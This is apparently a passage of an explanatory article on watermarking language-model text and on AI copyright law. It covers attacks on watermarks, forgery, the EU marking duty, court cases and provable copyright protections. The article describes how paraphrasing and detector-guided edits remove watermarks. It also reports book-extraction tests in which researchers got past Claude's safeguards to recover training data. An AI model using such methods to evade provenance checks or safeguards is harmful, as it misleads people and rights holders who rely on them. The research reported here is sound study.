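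Since then, plain paraphrasing by another model has proved a bigger problem than long chains of small edits. *VOW* (2026) compared several watermarks after GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna had reworded the text, and none remained reliably detectable. The paper's own scheme detected fewer than 10% of the reworded texts. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paraphrasing model with only 7 billion parameters reduced detection to 34.9% on one watermarked model and 57.0% on another, while largely preserving the meaning. These results are consistent with the proofs for weak watermarks, because a paraphrase changes more words than the proofs allow. They also support the practical conclusion of Zhang and colleagues, using a simpler attack than the one in the theorem.

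One response would be to watermark the ideas instead of the words. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson said that translation defeats his scheme and asked whether a watermark based on meaning could survive it. The *Sandcastles* experiments don't settle the question. They tested three watermarks, and the two based on meaning were the hardest to remove (Adaptive) and the easiest (SIR).

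Weak watermarks can still keep a model's output out of the next model's training data, because nobody is trying to hide that output, and they make cheating less convenient. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) expected determined attackers to get past watermarks, and asked regulators to base future rules on what watermarks can realistically do.

### Forgery

A watermark that survives more editing also lets a forger change more of a model's text and still have the model blamed for the result. Suppose a model writes a page about a bridge, including the sentence "The bridge is safe for heavy lorries", and somebody changes "safe" to "unsafe". The rest of the page still carries the watermark, so the detector attributes the altered page to the model.

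Worse forgeries are possible because the usual guarantee against false alarms covers only people who write independently of the key, as Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. Someone who has collected watermarked outputs, or who can query the detector, might compose a harmful text unlike anything the model wrote and still get the detector to flag it as watermarked. Honest writers are at some risk too, because as watermarked text spreads, people who read a lot of it may pick up wording that correlates with the key.

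Lin and colleagues call a watermark unforgeable if no efficient attacker can produce a flagged text that is far from every output the attacker has seen. Digital signatures are the standard protection against forgery, but they certify one exact message and fail if a single comma changes, so earlier watermarks that relied on them were not robust. The new scheme combines signatures with a hash function, which reduces a message to a short fingerprint. A program can use this scheme's fingerprints to tell whether another message differs in only a few places. The combined signature therefore accepts only near copies of what the model wrote.

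The altered page about the bridge would still pass, because it is a near copy. In such cases the detector can also recover the passage the model wrote, perhaps slightly shortened, so a teacher could compare it with a student's essay and see how much the student had changed. One version of the scheme has a public detection key, which lets anyone check a text without being able to forge one.

The scheme is both undetectable and robust, but its guarantees cover only substitutions, not the insertions and deletions that Golowich and Moitra worked to handle. The paper proves these guarantees but does not test the scheme on a working language model. Although the scheme can recover the original text, a person still has to judge how close a copy must be for its contents to count as the model's own.

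### Models that users run themselves

Most watermarks work only if the developer runs the program that draws the tokens. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run that program on their own computers and replace the watermarked draw with an ordinary one without losing quality.

In October 2024, Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed putting the watermark into the model's weights, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. The last layer of a network can add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score before the scores become probabilities. The scheme shifts every bias by a small random amount, so the model uses some tokens slightly more often and others slightly less. The list of shifts is the detection key. To check a text, the detector adds up the shifts for each distinct token in it. In ordinary text the positive and negative shifts roughly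 cancel, but text from the watermarked model contains more of the favoured tokens, so its total is positive. About 300 tokens of text are enough to detect the watermark.

An attacker who doesn't know the shifts cannot directly reverse them, and random changes mostly fail to cancel them. Christ and colleagues proved that removing the mark takes a much larger change than adding it did, by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the vocabulary size. In tests on two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, text quality fell to 0 out of 100 before the strongest attack reduced the detection rate to 50%.

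The proof assumes that the marked weights are the attacker's best guess at the original ones and, for detection from text, that the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer. Real users often train a downloaded model further, which can change every layer. In August 2026, *OpenStamp* still described poor resistance to later changes in the model as a key limitation of existing work. It also warned that outsiders can work out a watermark whose preferred tokens are the same in every context, as this scheme's are. The scheme is also not distortion-free, because it changes the model's probabilities.

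Developers can instead train a model on watermarked text until it reproduces the pattern by itself, but Christ and colleagues cite experiments in which further training removed this kind of watermark. For now, anyone who wants unmarked text can get it from an open model, even if companies watermark the output of their own services.

### Why companies held back

Aaronson spoke at the workshop for 21 minutes on the technical and political barriers to using watermarks, according to Class Central's *Watermarking LLM Outputs*. A year later, he said OpenAI had not deployed his scheme partly because it worried that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. Any company that watermarks alone runs this risk.

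Google nevertheless put a similar watermark, SynthID-Text, into its chatbot Gemini. Google DeepMind published the method and the results of a trial on real users in *Nature* the same month as the workshop. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference from the ordinary model in how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

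The trial is evidence that watermarks don't spoil the product. It does not show how customers react when they know that others can trace their text, which seems to have been closer to what worried OpenAI. Few outsiders could trace the text anyway, because Google required people to apply for its detector and was, in Aaronson's words, "stingy" with access. The watermark was therefore of little use to his colleagues who wanted to know whether students were cheating.

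### The marking duty in the European Union

A legal duty that binds every company in a market removes much of the competitive risk. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), systems that came onto the market after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, while older ones had until 2 December. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, granted the extra four months. California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow.

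The EU requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" only "as far as this is technically feasible", and the United Nations University (UNU) notes how much depends on that qualification. The requirement also allows for cost and the state of the art. The law therefore does not demand the strong watermark that Zhang and colleagues proved impossible. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, according to Anthropic.

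Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text for its model Claude and applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI, which had left Aaronson's scheme unused, announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reported that it covers eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that business customers elsewhere can opt in. OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken the mark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

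Some critics objected that watermarks must make writing worse because they influence word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Uuk (2026) summarises the exchange in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. For a distortion-free scheme, the objection is wrong about any single answer, because the watermark doesn't change the probability of each possible answer.

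Interpreting a detected mark is a harder problem, because the detector can suggest that Claude handled a text but not who had the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI signature if they use Claude to tidy or translate them. Anthropic says the risk is small for light proofreading because nearly all the words remain the writer's. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word.

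A missing watermark proves even less, because the text may be too short or someone may have paraphrased it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that, for six older Claude models, the watermark may be unreliable when developers change how randomly the model picks its words. CREATe reported that by then a developer had released a tool that he says removes the watermark from Claude's text. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite will remove the watermark and suggests that the resulting text may no longer count as AI-generated. That is plausible if a person rewrites the text, but not if another model does.

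Most readers still cannot check text for a watermark. In early December 2026, Anthropic's text detector was in private preview, open to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI is giving researchers access first. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) notes that the companies keep tight control of their detectors and keys. Public access could make watermarks easier to remove. In the *Sandcastles* experiments, the average removal rate before human review would have risen from 26% to 36% if the attacker could have watched the detector's score and stopped at the best moment.

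## Copyright: the lawsuits and the attempts at technical protection

A watermark can help show that a model wrote a text, but not whether the model copied it from someone else. At the workshop, Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, discussed about thirty lawsuits against developers for training models on copyrighted works. According to Class Central's *Will Copyright Derail Generative AI Technologies?*, Samuelson explained why existing precedents may not fully support the developers. If the developers lose, courts could award large damages or order them to destroy their models. The number of cases has kept growing, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new ones that month.

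The developers' main defence is fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A defendant has a better chance if the use is "transformative", meaning it gives the material a new purpose or character.

Developers often cite a 2015 appeals court decision that let Google scan whole libraries to build a search tool for books. Barak writes in *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that rulings like this led many legal scholars to think training was fair use too. But a language model, unlike Google's search tool, can write texts that compete with books. In 2023 the Supreme Court took a narrower view of what counts as transformative, in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which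 represents rights holders, argues that this ruling significantly undermines the older decisions that developers cite.

### What courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled in copyright cases about language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt reported in *Judge Alsup* (2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that other authors might win by proving "market dilution", in which machine-written books flood the market and reduce human authors' sales, even if none of those books is a copy. Both rulings depended on the evidence in each case, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to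 Case Records*.

Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated copies, and a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before fees and costs. That is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, the same list would have cost Anthropic about $72 billion, which helps explain why damages worry developers.

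The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books but kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about what Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. A settlement sets no precedent, so Alsup's view of training does not bind other courts.

A US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. ROSS had built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. ROSS's contractors wrote training questions using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points that its editors add to court opinions. ROSS argued that its use was transformative because its customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from public court opinions.

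The court rejected this argument, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions. The headnotes were quicker to use, but the court held that ease does not justify copying. It made no difference that ROSS had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's headnotes.

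Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the court's reasoning should worry companies sued over generative AI. That goes somewhat too far, because ROSS's system did not generate text and ROSS openly meant it to replace Westlaw, whereas a chatbot has many uses that don't compete with any particular novel. The court also stressed that the case was not about generative AI. In April, the same appeals court had found that UpCodes, a company, made transformative use of copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought the UpCodes decision might help AI developers but would be hard to apply to AI.

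A more direct test is under way in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The companies say their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them. The publishers say the companies copied the works, without a licence, to make competing products. In November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Samuelson joined one that supports neither side.

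Much of the dispute is about which kinds of harm count. The Copyright Alliance says that publishers already sell licences for AI training, so unlicensed training costs them income. The law professor Matthew Sag replies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that copyright owners have no right to control markets for transformative uses, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. He also considers market dilution a speculative, collective harm that doesn't suit a law of individual rights. Kang (2026) explains in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, fears judges would later apply the dilution theory to other technologies.

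### Evidence that models reproduce their training data

The companies' case is weaker if their models can repeat the works they trained on. According to Class Central's *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Production Language Models*, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described in a lecture for the Institute how researchers had recovered megabytes of training data from ChatGPT, even though the model had been trained to prevent this.

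In January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* reported similar tests with whole books on four commercial models. According to its abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced some entire books, with a score of 95.8% in one case, but only after the researchers had got past its safeguards. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and had reproduced 4.0% in the abstract's example. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking, and all four models are now old.

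In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025), Carlini had already warned lawyers against reading too much into this kind of research. His own papers were about privacy, so he and his co-authors looked for phone numbers and email addresses, while copyright cases usually concern creative work. They also tried to make models fail, so their results show the worst case and not what ordinary users see. They counted only the memorised text they could confirm. For the 2020 paper on GPT-2, for example, they checked just 1,800 candidates by hand and confirmed 600 memorised passages, a figure some people have since cited as the model's total.

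Lawyers have understated memorisation in a similar way. In one court filing, they said that an image model had produced only 109 copies in 175 million attempts. But the researchers had tested 350,000 training images, with 500 attempts each, so the right comparison was 109 out of 350,000. According to Carlini, even that rate is of little use in judging copyright questions, because the experiment was not designed to find creative work. The only safe conclusion is that models sometimes output training data.

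The first of these reservations does not apply to the book study, since novels are plainly creative work, but the second does, because the researchers were deliberately trying to extract the books. Sag argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". By that standard, a near-complete novel obtained by defeating safeguards would matter little. The Gemini and Grok results are harder to dismiss because the researchers got them without bypassing any safeguards.

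### Limiting how far a model can depend on one work

Yangsibo Huang, a researcher at Google, discussed what engineers could do about copyright, leaving fair use aside. According to Class Central's *Open Technical Questions in Generative AI Copyright and Risk Mitigation*, Huang covered how to measure what makes copying more likely, how well the available safeguards work, and how to pay owners fairly when infringement has occurred. Because a safeguard that passes every test may still fail on the next prompt, other researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee.

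A copyright owner must prove in court that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's text is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem therefore do not infringe each other's rights. The best-known attempt at technical protection, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), builds on these requirements. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never saw the work, and calls the first model near access-free (NAF) if its outputs are never much more likely than they would be under the safe one.

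In the strictest version, let E be any set of possible outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to a certain poem. If p(E) is the probability that the model produces one of them and q(E) is the probability under the safe model, then

p(E) ≤ 2^k × q(E),

where k is a number of bits. Suppose k is 10 and the safe model would produce something like the poem with probability 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion. The real model then does so with probability at most 2^−40, about one in a trillion.

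Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. The developer removes duplicates from the data, splits it into two halves and trains a model on each, so that each work is in only one half. For each possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. Suppose that, for some prompt, the first model gives 0.4 to a poem it has memorised, the second gives 0.4 to a different memorised poem, and they agree on everything else. Each model gives almost no probability to the other's poem, so the combined model almost never produces either. Scaling the remaining 0.6 up to 1 multiplies probabilities by about 1.7, so k is about 0.7.

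In one experiment, Vyas and colleagues added several copies of two pictures to a set of training images. The models they trained on this set reproduced the pictures, but a combined model, built with a variant of the method, was very unlikely to produce either.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, discussed the limits of this guarantee in a lecture that Class Central lists as *Differential Privacy in the Clean Room*. His later paper, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025), gives the details and proves that NAF models can reproduce training data word for word.

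The two-model method can fail because k depends on the prompt. Suppose the training program also builds a table that lists each work under a short description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a user types in the description of a certain poem, the model trained on the half containing the poem returns it with probability 1. The other model has no entry for the poem and gives it a probability of, say, 2^−50. The poem is the only text that both models could produce, so after the probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1, the combined model always returns it. The inequality still holds, but k is 50 for this prompt, so the inequality allows the poem any probability up to 2^50 × 2^−50 = 1.

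No developer would add such a table on purpose, but a model that has memorised a work may behave as if it had one. Cohen cites experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators with a similar safeguard. With a picture's original caption as the prompt, 0.40% of outputs were infringing copies, and prompts optimised to elicit such copies raised this to 8.52%. Their safeguard differed somewhat from the published one, but Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of a weakness.

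A fixed limit on k for all prompts also fails because small leaks can add up over many answers. For example, a model could answer each question with the next bit of its training data, starting with the first bit for question 1. A safe model that tossed a coin would give the same answer half the time, so k is only 1 for each question. But someone who asked 8,000 questions would have 1,000 characters of the training data, at eight bits per character.

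There is also the legal objection that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that the same text would have come from somewhere else, a point Cohen quotes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. This matters less if the safe model is very unlikely to produce the text, because then the real model will hardly ever produce it either.

### Blameless users and the clean room

No model can stop every user from copying, since anybody can paste in a poem and ask the model to repeat it. Cohen therefore wants to protect only "blameless" users, who do nothing to cause the copying. The idea comes from the "clean room" that engineers use to make a compatible product without infringing. The team building the product receives a description of what it must do but never sees the original, so any resemblance comes from independent work.

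For a given copyrighted work, Cohen imagines retraining the model without the work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work with that model would be at most β, a small number. This must hold for every copyrighted work, including those the user has read elsewhere. A training method offers clean-room protection if every blameless user also has a small chance of copying with the real model, however many prompts they use.

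Cohen suggests a β of about 2^−50, based on what he calls a very crude argument. Claude Shannon's estimates of how predictable English is imply that a passage of 77 to 167 characters, or two to four lines of a Shakespeare sonnet, contains about 100 bits of free choice. If that is the shortest passage copyright protects, and infringement means matching half of those bits, the odds of infringing by chance are about 2^−50.

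Differential privacy can provide this protection. It guarantees that adding or removing one item of training data barely changes what a training method produces. In the basic form, such a change makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. The guarantee covers the trained model as a whole, so unlike NAF's, it does not weaken as users ask more questions.

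But the guarantee covers only one item at a time. If ten web pages quote the same song, removing one leaves nine for the model to learn from. Cohen therefore requires a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. It could include the cover of the Beatles album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It could include any number of *Mona Lisa* parodies that don't borrow from one another, because the painting is out of copyright. Buying licences is not enough, because a model could still learn the original from several licensed adaptations.

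Cohen proves that, under these conditions, a blameless user's chance of copying is at most (e^ε × N + 1) × β, where N is the number of copyrighted works that the dataset draws on. With a million works, ε = 1 and β = 2^−50, that is about one in 400 million. Most practical methods also allow a small probability δ that the privacy guarantee fails, which adds N × δ to the limit. With a million works, a δ of one in a million would add 1 to the limit, making it useless. Cohen notes that counting all N works is too pessimistic, because a user who wants a realistic picture of a bird is unlikely to produce the Cat in the Hat.

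Cohen accepts that this is infeasible for the initial training of large models. Differential privacy generally requires more data for the same quality, and someone would have to trace every quotation, parody and adaptation in the data to make it golden. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is more promising. A company could commission tens of thousands of new items for it, but this would protect only against copying from those items, not from whatever the original model had memorised.

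Also, nobody can check whether a user is blameless, and even the user can't be sure. Cohen concedes that he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, only a strong belief that he could do it himself. But he proposes a rule that would let courts divide the cost without settling this question. The developer would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could establish by examining the data.

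### Why safe outputs don't make training lawful

A developer could meet Cohen's conditions and still lose in court over how it trained the model. Both his definition and NAF concern what a model produces, and Barak notes that the work on NAF does not address fair use. In *Bartz*, the unlawful act was building a library of pirated books, so changing Claude's outputs could not have made it lawful. ROSS lost even though its customers saw only public court opinions. If judges accept the market dilution theory, a developer could be liable for training a model even if the model never reproduces text from a book.

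A victory for OpenAI in New York would not make every output lawful. Even if training is fair use, a user who publishes a chapter that a model has copied from a novel may still infringe the novelist's copyright.
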